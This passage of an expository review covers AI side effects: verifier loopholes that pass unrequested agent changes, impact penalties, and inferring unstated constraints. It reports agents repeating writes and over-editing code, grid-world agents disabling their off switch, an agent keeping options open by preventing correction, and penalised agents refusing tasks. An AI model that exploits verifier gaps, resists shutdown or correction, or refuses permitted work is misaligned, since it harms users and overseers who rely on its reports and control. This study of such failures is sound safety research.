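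Repeated writes seem to be especially common. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a study by Li (2026) in which leading agents repeated a write in 56–74% of cases where the outcome of the first attempt was still pending or the same request arrived twice.

### Verifiers that pass the extra change

An agent that makes extra changes will learn to stop only if making them lowers its reward. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tests whether the reward would fall. Abrich took correct runs on the two benchmarks, edited them by hand to introduce a mistake, and submitted them to each benchmark's own verifier. WorkArena has agents fill in forms and order items on a business website.

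| Edit | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Leave work out or get it wrong | 168 of 168 rejected | 84 of 93 rejected, the other 9 harmless |
| Add an unrequested change | 6 confirmed passes in 48 runs | 36 passes in 36 runs |

The verifiers caught every harmful omission. In AppWorld, the unrequested change was a repeat of the run's last write. The tests rejected nine of these runs. In another 33 that passed, the repeat added nothing that AppWorld's counters recorded, so Abrich did not count them as errors. The remaining six, from two kinds of task, were real failures of the tests. One task asks the agent to send a payment request to each coworker who has not paid for a shared dinner. The correct run sends three requests, and the edited run sends a fourth, asking one coworker to pay twice. AppWorld's tests match requests to debts by the receiver's name, so the duplicate merges with the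 original. Adding a check on the number of requests fixed this.

WorkArena has a check for extra changes. A script on the page sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the verifier reads it. When Abrich ran the verifier after every field entry, it caught extra fields filled first and extra drop-down menus filled last, but it still passed all eight runs in which the agent filled an extra text or reference field last.

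Three published reinforcement learning methods train on AppWorld tasks that include the payment task and compute the reward from the tests alone, so all three would give full reward despite the duplicate request. As with the two hospital routes of equal length, training would neither encourage nor discourage the extra request. Abrich trained no agent and wrote his edits after reading the verifiers' code, so his counts show where the tests miss changes, but not how often agents make them. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request repeated the call, though all 29 failed the task's tests.

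Abrich suggests comparing the entire final state with the expected one, instead of adding checks one at a time. The comparison has to ignore details like timestamps and allow for tasks with several good outcomes. It also requires someone to specify the expected state for every task.

### A penalty on impact

Researchers working on side effects have looked for a penalty that needs no such list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

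$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

The first term is the task reward. The state s′ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised.

One simple measure is whether the robot could still get back to the baseline. It treats all irreversible damage alike, so a robot that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count how many states the robot's actions have put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is the expected value of γᵣ raised to the number of steps the quickest route takes. It is 1 if the robot is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

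$$d(x;x')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\big[R(x';y)-R(x;y)\big]_{+}$$

Here x is the actual state, x′ is the baseline and n is the number of states. The plus sign means that a state the robot has made easier to reach counts as 0.

Suppose ten water jugs stand along the hospital robot's route. Each is either intact or broken, which gives 1,024 combinations, and the robot can reach any of them at the start. With γᵣ = 1, how far away a combination is does not affect d. Breaking one jug puts half the combinations out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking a second raises d to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999.

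The penalty now grows with the damage, but each broken jug adds half as much as the one before, so the penalty for ten is only twice the penalty for one. The penalty also doesn't depend on how much a change matters. Any permanent change to a feature with two possible values removes half the combinations, whether the feature is a jug being intact or a patient being alive. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. That would help, but people would again have to state what matters.

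### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. These are goals the robot does not pursue but might be given one day. The penalty measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

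$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the robot could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Dividing by the total attainable return keeps the penalty from depending on the units used to score the auxiliary goals.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals and could earn 10, 8 and 2 on them if it waited. After breaking a jug, it could earn 10, 3 and 2. The penalty is the change of 5 divided by the total of 20, or 0.25. Multiplied by λ = 0.67, this reduces the robot's reward by about 0.17. If the task is worth 1, the robot will still break the jug when the only alternative is to give up.

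The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble the values the designer forgot. Turner and colleagues generated theirs by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 such goals, but found that five were enough, probably because very different goals depend on the same things, such as a working robot and intact objects.

The formula penalises increases in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include increases because a robot that disables its own off switch can achieve more on nearly every goal than one that is about to shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to disabling the switch. However, penalising increases also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

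Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a more formal justification. They assume that the designer does not yet know the true reward but will reveal it later, with probability p at each step. They prove that until then the best policy maximises the reward the designer expects, minus a penalty for losing the ability to pursue whatever the true reward turns out to be. The weight on that penalty is p/(1 − p), which is 1/9 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.5. They write that the weight grows without limit as p approaches 0, but p/(1 − p) shrinks to 0. Shrinking to 0 makes sense, because an agent that will never learn the true reward has no reason to preserve its ability to pursue it.

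The same paper warns that an agent may keep its own options open at people's expense, for example by preventing them from correcting it. The theorem covers only the agent's future abilities.

### Choosing the baseline

Every impact penalty compares the world with some other world, and each way of choosing that other world rewards some strange behaviour.

The starting state is the simplest baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant, where a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. But if the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can never be restored, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, which the researchers call interference. On a scale where 0 is the bad behaviour and 1 the ideal, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline scored 0, while an agent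 with no penalty scored 0.8.

Comparing with a world in which the robot never acted removes that incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt before it is destroyed. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalised for it on every later step. Agents using the discounted version of relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, suppose the hospital robot stays at the nurses' station for 20 steps after a delivery and loses 0.5 points on each because the medicines would otherwise still be in the pharmacy. It could avoid nearly all of that 10-point penalty by taking the medicines away again at once.

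The third option, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives one penalty when it lifts the vase and has no reason to put it back. This baseline misses delayed harm unless the agent also predicts what each action will lead to. Even then it can fail, as Krakovna and colleagues show in their 2020 paper. For example, an agent must open its front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door would not reduce the penalty, and the agent leaves it open.

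An agent undoes its own effects both when it closes the door and when it puts the vase back on the belt. People want it to close the door but not to put the vase back, and an impact measure has no information about which effects they wanted. The task reward can supply some of that information. If the agent received its 50 points for the vase being intact at the end, rather than for lifting it, it would lose the reward by putting the vase back.

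Doing nothing can also be a harmful default. For a car on a winding road, it means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that, under this default, the driver is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but designers have to work out such a default separately for each kind of task.

An inaction baseline also gives the robot no reason to stop harm that is already under way. If a porter's rattling trolley is about to wake five patients, they wake in the baseline too, so the robot receives no penalty for letting it happen. This is deliberate in the 2020 paper, which does not count these outcomes as side effects because the agent did not cause them. A hospital that wants as few wakings as possible, whoever causes them, will need a separate reward for preventing them. If the penalty covers increases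 as well as losses, that reward may also have to outweigh a penalty for helping.

### Results in simulated worlds

Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five small grid worlds. An agent with no impact penalty pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bumped into a person, and disabled its off switch.

| Design | Crate | Person | Off switch | Rescued vase | Moving pallet |
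|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
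| Attainable utility, full version | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The full version uses the step-by-step baseline and penalises both gains and losses. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with those two choices, so the table is mainly evidence about baselines and gives little evidence about which measure is better. The full version had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it could not predict the shutdown.

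Krakovna and colleagues tested eight values of the penalty weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer whose reward omits a value has no such measure. Turner and colleagues suggest the more practical approach of starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent begins to do its job. This requires no knowledge of the omitted value, and it errs on the side of an agent that does too little.

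Attainable utility preservation has also worked in larger simulations. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to four tasks in SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells in the game live or die according to their neighbours, so the effects of a single move can spread across the grid. With one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks with modest overhead and avoided many side effects.

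### Harm that leaves every option open

None of these tests resembles the hospital ward. Unlike a broken vase, which stays broken, a patient who wakes will usually fall asleep again, and the robot can then do everything it could do before.

Suppose the patients are asleep in half of all possible states, they need 60 steps to settle after the robot wakes them, and the robot incurs the penalty once. The ward route earns four more points than the detour, so the penalty protects the patients only if β times the measured impact is more than 4.

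| How relative reachability is set up | Measured impact of waking the ward | β must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ignored (γᵣ = 1) | 0 | no value works |
| Distance counts (γᵣ = 0.99) | 0.23 | 18 |
| Distance ignored, but the state records whether the ward has slept without interruption tonight | 0.5 | 8 |

If the penalty ignores distance, the robot wakes the patients every night, however large β is. With γᵣ = 0.99, the robot is penalised, but only for the delay before the ward is quiet again. Patients who fell back asleep faster would therefore get less protection, even if waking them did just as much harm.

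The last row gives the strongest protection. The robot can permanently destroy an uninterrupted night, so the measure detects the loss. But the designer has to include uninterrupted sleep in the description of the world's state, and a designer who forgot about sleep when writing the reward would probably leave it out there too.

Attainable utility preservation has the same weakness. With random auxiliary goals, it would penalise the 60-step delay, but perhaps only weakly. With an auxiliary goal of keeping the ward asleep, it would penalise the delay fully, but a designer who remembered to include that goal could have put the same value in the reward.

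The theorem about later correction helps explain why. It divides what matters into the reward collected before the correction and the ability to collect reward afterwards. The impact penalty protects only that ability. Sleep that patients lose tonight falls under the reward collected before the correction, for which the robot still relies on the designer's current guess. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021), lists attainable utility preservation and most of the other methods it classifies as addressing irreversible effects.

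Privacy is even harder to protect this way, because a robot that reads a patient's file does not change it. SABENCH does not count reads, and Lia and Dipta never flag an agent for reading or logging into an app. An agent could therefore open every medical record in the hospital and still score perfectly on both measures of unrequested change.

### Jobs that require large changes

Some tasks require a large impact. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They propose balancing the task reward against the impact penalty, so that the reward for making the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from walking into a vase does not exceed the penalty for breaking it. This works when the required change is small or the task is worth a lot.

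Suppose the hospital asks its robot to clear out a storeroom, for a reward of 10. Working carefully takes four steps and has a measured impact of 0.8, nearly all of it from the clearing itself. Working carelessly takes two steps but damages some shelves, which raises the impact to 0.9.

| Choice | Return | At β = 5 | At β = 10 | At β = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 − 0.8β | 2 | −2 | −14 |
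| Careless | 8 − 0.9β | 3.5 | −1 | −14.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful option beats the careless one only when β is above 20, but the robot stops doing the job at a much lower value, so no value of β makes it do the job carefully. Lowering β until the robot starts working, as Turner and colleagues suggest, would make it damage the shelves.

Attainable utility preservation has a similar built-in limit. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can then achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore exactly λ. Finishing earns a reward of 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

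One remedy is to exempt the changes the user asked for. If clearing the storeroom carries no penalty and only changes to the shelves are penalised, the careful option returns 6 and the careless one 8 − 0.1β, so the careful option scores higher for any β above 20. But then somebody has to specify what the request covers, as SABENCH does for each of its 201 tasks.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe another approach, which ranks the task above its side effects but allows some slack. The agent finds the best return it could get on the task, considers every policy whose return falls short of that by no more than the slack, and picks the one with the fewest side effects. With a slack of 2, the robot clears the storeroom carefully, and with a slack of 4 it takes the detour around the ward. The approach succeeds where no value of β does. Because the task comes first, the robot never refuses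 a job, however much harm the job requires, so the researchers consider the approach unsuitable where safety is critical. The agent learns which effects are bad from people's feedback, so it cannot avoid a harm that nobody reports.

### Impact penalties for language models

The original methods do not transfer easily to language-model agents. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond grid worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three obstacles to using attainable utility preservation: it requires knowing the best achievable return for each auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and it does not guarantee any particular rate of violations.

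Overman and Bayati's alternative keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other language models. Several of these overseers score each action the agent is considering, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and their scores for a cautious default action. The weight λ rises after a violation and falls after a harmless step, much like the Lagrange multiplier in a constrained MDP. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations then settles at or below a chosen target, provided that the default action is harmless, the penalty for every other action is above zero, and the system can observe each violation.

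They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with human labels for ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The results below are for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
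| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The first reduction in violations came with no trade-off, but later ones came with substantial trade-offs. This is encouraging for a method that needs no retraining. Overman and Bayati assigned each overseer a value to watch, such as honesty or fairness, and a separate model counted violations from a fixed list of categories. However, a value that no overseer scores adds nothing to the penalty, so the method gives up the main attraction of an impact penalty.

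That experiment applied the penalty when the agent chose its actions, not during training. No published experiment seems to have trained a language-model agent with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation in its reward, and Abrich mentions a side-effect penalty only as future work. Identifying what the agent changed would be easier in software than with a robot, because a developer can copy a test database, let the agent work on one copy, and compare it with the untouched one.

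The closest work on training concerns programming. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) finds that coding models asked to repair an error often rewrite code that was not broken. The rewritten code can still pass every test, but reviewers have to check many more lines. Telling the models to preserve the original code helped most of them considerably. Reinforcement learning also made their edits more faithful to the original on problems unlike those in training, and it damaged their general coding ability less than fine-tuning on examples did. This is good evidence that models can learn restraint where researchers know the smallest correct repair.

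Most tasks have no single smallest fix. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) notes that measures based on a reference solution count every difference from it as unneeded, although another programmer's fix might be just as good. It mentions that reinforcement learning could reward smaller changes. It also describes a less demanding check, in which the agent reviews all its changes before submitting, justifies each in one line, and removes any it cannot justify.

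Prompts of this kind can also reduce unrequested changes in office work. In SABENCH, one added instruction told agents to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. It cut unauthorised writes by 52–71% in the three models tested, but the share of requests they fulfilled fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Kovalenko and Redchych instead label every tool by what it does. A tool may compute something, read data, write data in a way that someone can correct later, or do something irreversible such as sending an email. A program can then check, without a human or a judge model, whether an agent asked for confirmation before each irreversible step. They trained small models on examples that passed this check. The models learned to ask for confirmation, but this behaviour transferred only partly to a shopping site with unfamiliar tools, apparently because it was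 tied to the names of familiar ones. Adding examples of what not to do brought no further improvement. Under these labels, opening a patient's file counts as a read, and the only rule for reads is not to repeat one unless something has changed since.

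## Inferring unstated constraints from human behaviour

The hospital's porters know which changes people mind, but an impact penalty doesn't include that information. If a porter takes the detour every night, although the route through the ward is shorter, something is keeping the porter out of the ward. A designer who notices this can look for the rule that best explains the detour and give that rule to the robot, even if nobody at the hospital ever wrote it down.

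This approach is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, or inverse constraint learning. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a whole reward function from people's behaviour. In constraint learning, the designer already knows the task reward and infers only the constraints it omits. The evidence for a constraint is the return that people give up, as when a porter takes the detour and earns 2 instead of 6.

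### How much a detour proves

To weigh this evidence, the designer needs a model of how people choose. The usual one assumes that people favour routes with higher returns but do not always take the best:

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

Here ξ is a route, R(ξ) is its return, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all available routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how closely people follow the reward, and at β = 0 they choose at random.

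Suppose β = 1 and the porter cannot refuse the delivery. If no rule bans the ward, the porter takes the detour with probability e²/(e⁶ + e²), or about 0.018. If a rule does ban it, the detour is the only route left, so the probability is 1. Seeing one porter take the detour therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 56 to 1 in favour of a ban, and seeing three porters independently take it gives about 170,000 to 1.

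That figure depends heavily on β. If β is 0.25, the same three porters' detours favour the ban by only about 51 to 1. The figure also compares just two explanations. A locked ward door would also make the probability of the detour 1, so watching more porters take the detour can't help the designer tell a rule from a lock. The difference matters once the hospital gives its robot a key card, because the robot could then open a locked door but should still obey a rule.

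### Finding constraints one at a time

In a real building there are many possible rules. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for searching through them. Each candidate bans a single state, a single action or a single feature, meaning a property that several states or actions can share, such as being in a ward. The algorithm repeats five steps:

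1. Predict how often people would take each route, given the task reward and the bans found so far.
2. Discard any candidate that an observed person violated.
3. For each remaining candidate, add up the predicted probability of all the routes it would rule out.
4. Pick the candidate that rules out the most.
5. Predict people's routes again with this ban in place. If the prediction is closer to the observed behaviour by more than a set threshold, keep the ban and start again. Otherwise drop it and stop.

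Step 4 works because a ban affects the likelihood of the observed routes only through Z. It does not change their returns, but it removes other routes from the sum, which makes the observed routes more probable. In the hospital, a ban on the ward rules out 98.2% of the predicted probability. A ban on the quiet corridor contradicts what the porters did, and a ban on the chapel rules out almost nothing because no sensible delivery route passes it.

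The algorithm measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed frequencies match. The ward ban lowers the divergence from about 4 to 0, a drop far larger than the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose. No further ban can improve the prediction, so the search ends.

The stopping rule is important because, if the algorithm could choose any combination of bans, the best explanation would always be that everything the porters did not do is forbidden, including visits to the chapel and the canteen. Choosing one ban at a time loses relatively little. Scobee and Sastry prove that two bans chosen this way rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and that the guarantee for longer lists never drops below about 63%.

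In a test of the algorithm, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The reward function came from earlier walks through the empty space. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered as off-limits and wrongly included three free squares.

Listing routes and candidates becomes impractical in larger settings. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the loop that newer methods use. The loop trains a policy to maximise the task reward under the current constraint, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. The classifier becomes the new constraint. In the hospital example, the first policy would go through the ward, the classifier would flag the ward because the robot enters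 it and the porters don't, and the next policy would take the detour.

### Rules that people sometimes break

Because of step 2, the algorithm can never infer the ban if even one porter crosses the ward, perhaps with medicine for a dying patient. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) infers penalties instead of bans. The method assumes that people follow the task reward minus an unknown penalty on each feature, and it adjusts the penalties until the model encounters each feature as often as people do.

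If porters cross the ward on a share p of their trips, the penalty w that reproduces this is

$$w=4+\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Trips on which porters cross the ward | Inferred penalty | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 | Always takes the detour |
| 50% | 4 | Finds both routes equally good |
| 80% | 2.6 | Always crosses the ward |

The last row illustrates the most obvious objection to learning from people: common behaviour can be wrong. The robot can also behave worse than the people it learned from. The model's porters only tend to choose higher returns, while the robot always chooses the highest, so it follows on every trip a habit that porters follow on four trips in five.

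Glazier and colleagues tested their method on simulated grids in which one move in ten was replaced by a random one. With a suitable threshold, the method almost never inferred a penalty where none existed. Agents that carried their penalties over to a new grid also learned faster and earned more reward than agents that started afresh. Penalties on colours or actions are more useful here than a list of banned squares because they can still apply when the layout changes.

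However, the tests counted only false alarms, not missed constraints. Glazier and colleagues argue that missed constraints are misleading to count, since a forbidden area that no reasonable route approaches does not affect the data. That is fair when comparing algorithms, but a hospital worried about omitted values would still want to know how many the method misses.

### Treating ordinary behaviour as a guide

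Wu and Lin's ethics shaping relies on the majority openly. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing. Their method can therefore use records of people jogging or shopping to train a delivery robot, which are much easier to collect than expert deliveries. It adds the following term to the task reward:

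$$H(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n D & \text{if the agent favours } a \text{ more than people do, and } P_H(a\mid s)<\tau_n\\ +c_p D & \text{if the agent favours } a \text{ less than people do, and } P_H(a\mid s)>\tau_p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

P_H is the probability that people take action a in state s, and D is the divergence between the agent's choices and people's in that state. The thresholds τₙ and τₚ define "almost nobody does this" and "almost everybody does this", and cₙ and cₚ set the size of the penalty and the bonus.

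In one test, a robot had to cross a room to fetch milk. The room contained sixteen babies, five of them crying, and the task reward did not account for them. There were 48,620 equally short routes, so the robot could look after the babies without losing any time. With ethics shaping, it learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. It comforted more of them than the simulated humans did because it could plan its whole route to reach them. In a driving test, the trained agent hit far fewer injured cats with no significant change in collisions.

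The "human" records in these tests came from random walks that followed ethical rules Wu and Lin had written. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover rules from behaviour that follows them, but they provide no evidence that real human behaviour follows such rules. Glazier and colleagues also expect the method to find many constraints that do not exist, because it treats rare actions as suspect. If porters seldom use the fire stairs, the robot could lose reward for using them.

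### Keeping the learned policy separate

The Pac-Man agent that Knoks and Slavkovik criticise comes from *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018). It switches between a careful policy, trained on a reward inferred from examples, and a greedy policy, trained on the game's score. The examples came from 100 games played by a program that avoided eating ghosts but made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. The careful policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, while the greedy policy averaged 1,676 points.

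The orchestrator, which picks a policy at each step, learns from a weighted mix of both rewards, with weight λ on the inferred one. When λ was 0.215 or less, the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. Such a jump would be expected if λ sets how much of one reward the agent will give up for the other. At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator used the careful policy whenever Pac-Man could eat a ghost and the greedy policy the rest of the time.

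This division is sensible because the greedy policy cannot break the rule when there is nothing to eat. It is also easy to audit, since a hospital could check which policy controlled its robot each time it passed a ward.

But Noothigattu and colleagues had already singled out eating ghosts as relevant, and the demonstrations determined only how good or bad it was. The inferred reward had only four terms, one of which was the number of ghosts eaten, and the orchestrator's only information about the game was the distance to the nearest edible ghost. If the hospital's features were steps, deliveries and floor colour, the reward inferred from the porters' behaviour by the same method might penalise the colour of the ward's floor. The designer then risks leaving a relevant feature off the list, rather than leaving a constraint out of the reward.

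### Preferences in the state people leave behind

A designer can sometimes learn from people without watching them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that a robot usually starts work in a place where people have been acting for some time. If a fragile vase stands intact in a busy room, the people there have probably been taking care not to break it.

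Their algorithm considers every history that could have led to the state the robot finds, s₀. For each possible set of human preferences θ, it adds up the probabilities of those histories:

$$P(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0}P(\text{history}\mid\theta)$$

It then selects the preferences that make the observed state most likely and adds them, weighted, to the task reward. The table compares it with three alternatives in small simulated rooms where a person called Alice has been living.

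| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Preferences inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Leave a moving toy train alone | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Harvest apples without being told to | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without being told to | fails | fails | fails | passes |
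| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual path | fails | passes | passes | fails |

The agent penalised for any change immediately broke the toy train to stop it from moving. Both penalties also discouraged the agent from using up a battery, even though Alice wanted the train to run. Inference did better because it could tell which changes she wanted.

This inference fails for the far-away vase. No reasonable route of Alice's would have hit that vase, so its survival is no evidence of her wishes. When Shah and colleagues removed the robot's knowledge of where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have broken the vase and learned to avoid the vase.

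The method can only use evidence that lasts. If the robot arrives just after a porter's delivery and finds the patients asleep, this favours a ban on the ward by 56 to 1, the same as if the robot had watched the porter take the detour. But if patients fall back asleep 60 steps after waking and the robot arrives later than that, they will be asleep whichever route the porter took. The method also misses preferences that people did nothing to satisfy. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there.

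The original algorithm also needed hand-written features and a full model of the environment. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned features and a learned model that runs backwards in time. The new version reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it. This is progress in scale, but recovering a skill from a snapshot of an expert is a different task from inferring what people avoid.

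### Different constraints, same behaviour

Different constraints can produce exactly the same behaviour, as in the case of the locked door. Researchers call this general difficulty identifiability. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that some of this ambiguity remains however many safe demonstrations there are.

Suppose a porter's loaded trolley takes three steps to stop from full speed. To stay out of the ward, the porter must never be two steps from its door and heading towards it at full speed. The porter therefore behaves the same way under the rule "do not enter the ward" as under the wider rule "do not get into a position from which you cannot avoid entering the ward". Qadri and colleagues show that the best policies under the two rules are identical, and that an idealised learning algorithm recovers the wider rule.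 Control engineers call the set of states that the wider rule forbids a backward reachable tube. A shield computes much the same set from a model when it stops the robot entering at 9:58 to keep it out of the ward after 10.

The learned constraint already includes the trolley's stopping distance, which is convenient for a robot that brakes the same way. A lighter robot that stops sooner would be needlessly cautious. A heavier robot that needs five steps to stop could obey the constraint at four steps from the door and still end up among the patients. Qadri and colleagues therefore warn against simply transferring learned constraints to systems that move differently.

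Unstated constraints can also concern the order of actions, such as "warn the nurse before going in", which a ban on places cannot express. To capture such rules, *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns temporal logic formulas. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that earlier trained policies violate. The method then trains a new policy under that formula and resumes the search.

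The learned formulas are readable and often close to the true rules. In one task, the true rule was to visit a red, a green and a blue region in that order. One learned formula had a different structure but used almost the same distances, and policies that obeyed it broke the true rule in 18.5% of runs. When a simulated gripper had to insert a peg into holes at new angles, policies trained with the learned constraints broke the true rule in 63.3% of runs, though usually only slightly, and all the competing methods did worse. Cho and colleagues attribute part of this to training that lets the policy trade the constraint against reward, so the formulas may be better than the 63.3% figure suggests.

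Observing more varied behaviour can settle some of these questions. A designer who has seen only the night shift cannot tell whether the ward door is locked. If day porters walk freely through the ward at noon, the door is not locked, and the rule probably concerns night-time or sleep.

### Constraints that nobody had a reason to test

A constraint affects behaviour only if someone would otherwise have broken it. This is why the algorithm misses the vase Alice never had to walk around. Scobee and Sastry had the same problem on a simulated grid. Their method failed to infer a ban on moving diagonally up and left because people heading for the bottom right corner would hardly ever move that way.

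One remedy is to request demonstrations that test the uncertain constraint. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, model the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, which provides an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. Their algorithm finds the most uncertain point on the estimated boundary of the forbidden region. It then picks a start and a goal such that the shortest permitted path between them should touch that point, and prompts an expert for a demonstration.

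For a simulated quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the learned constraint classified 99.2% of test points correctly when the algorithm chose the starts and goals, compared with 94.2% when they were random. The algorithm's choices also worked better than random ones on three obstacles with a simulated wheeled vehicle, and on a real robot arm. In the hospital, the algorithm might ask a porter to make a delivery whose shortest route passes through the records room. If the porter goes around, the designer learns something that years of ordinary deliveries might never have revealed. The designer could also ask the porter why. Shah and colleagues suggest something similar when inferred preferences conflict with the stated task.

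Another problem is that many methods need examples of violations. Some let the learner explore, so in the hospital it would have to wake patients to learn that porters avoid waking them. Others use existing records from policies that may have broken the rule. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) generates the violations in simulation. The method learns from safe demonstrations how the system moves, makes small random changes to the expert's actions, and simulates what would have happened. It keeps the changed runs that earn more reward than the expert did and trains a neural network to mark them as forbidden.

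The justification is a short proof by contradiction. Suppose the expert earned the highest return possible within the rules, and a changed run earns more, counting the best permitted return from the point where it ends. If the changed run broke no rule, the expert could have followed it and earned more, contradicting the first assumption. The changed run must therefore break a rule somewhere. In the hospital, a simulated trip through the ward returns 6 against the porter's 2, so it counts as a violation, which the simulation establishes without waking any patients.

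In four simulated mazes, the learned forbidden region overlapped the true one by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The leading earlier method scored 0.43, even though it also had access to records that might contain violations. In five harder robot-control tasks, policies trained with the new constraint spent 35% to 97% fewer time steps in violation than policies trained with the earlier method, though they collected less reward on three of the tasks. This looks like a clear improvement among methods that work from fixed data.

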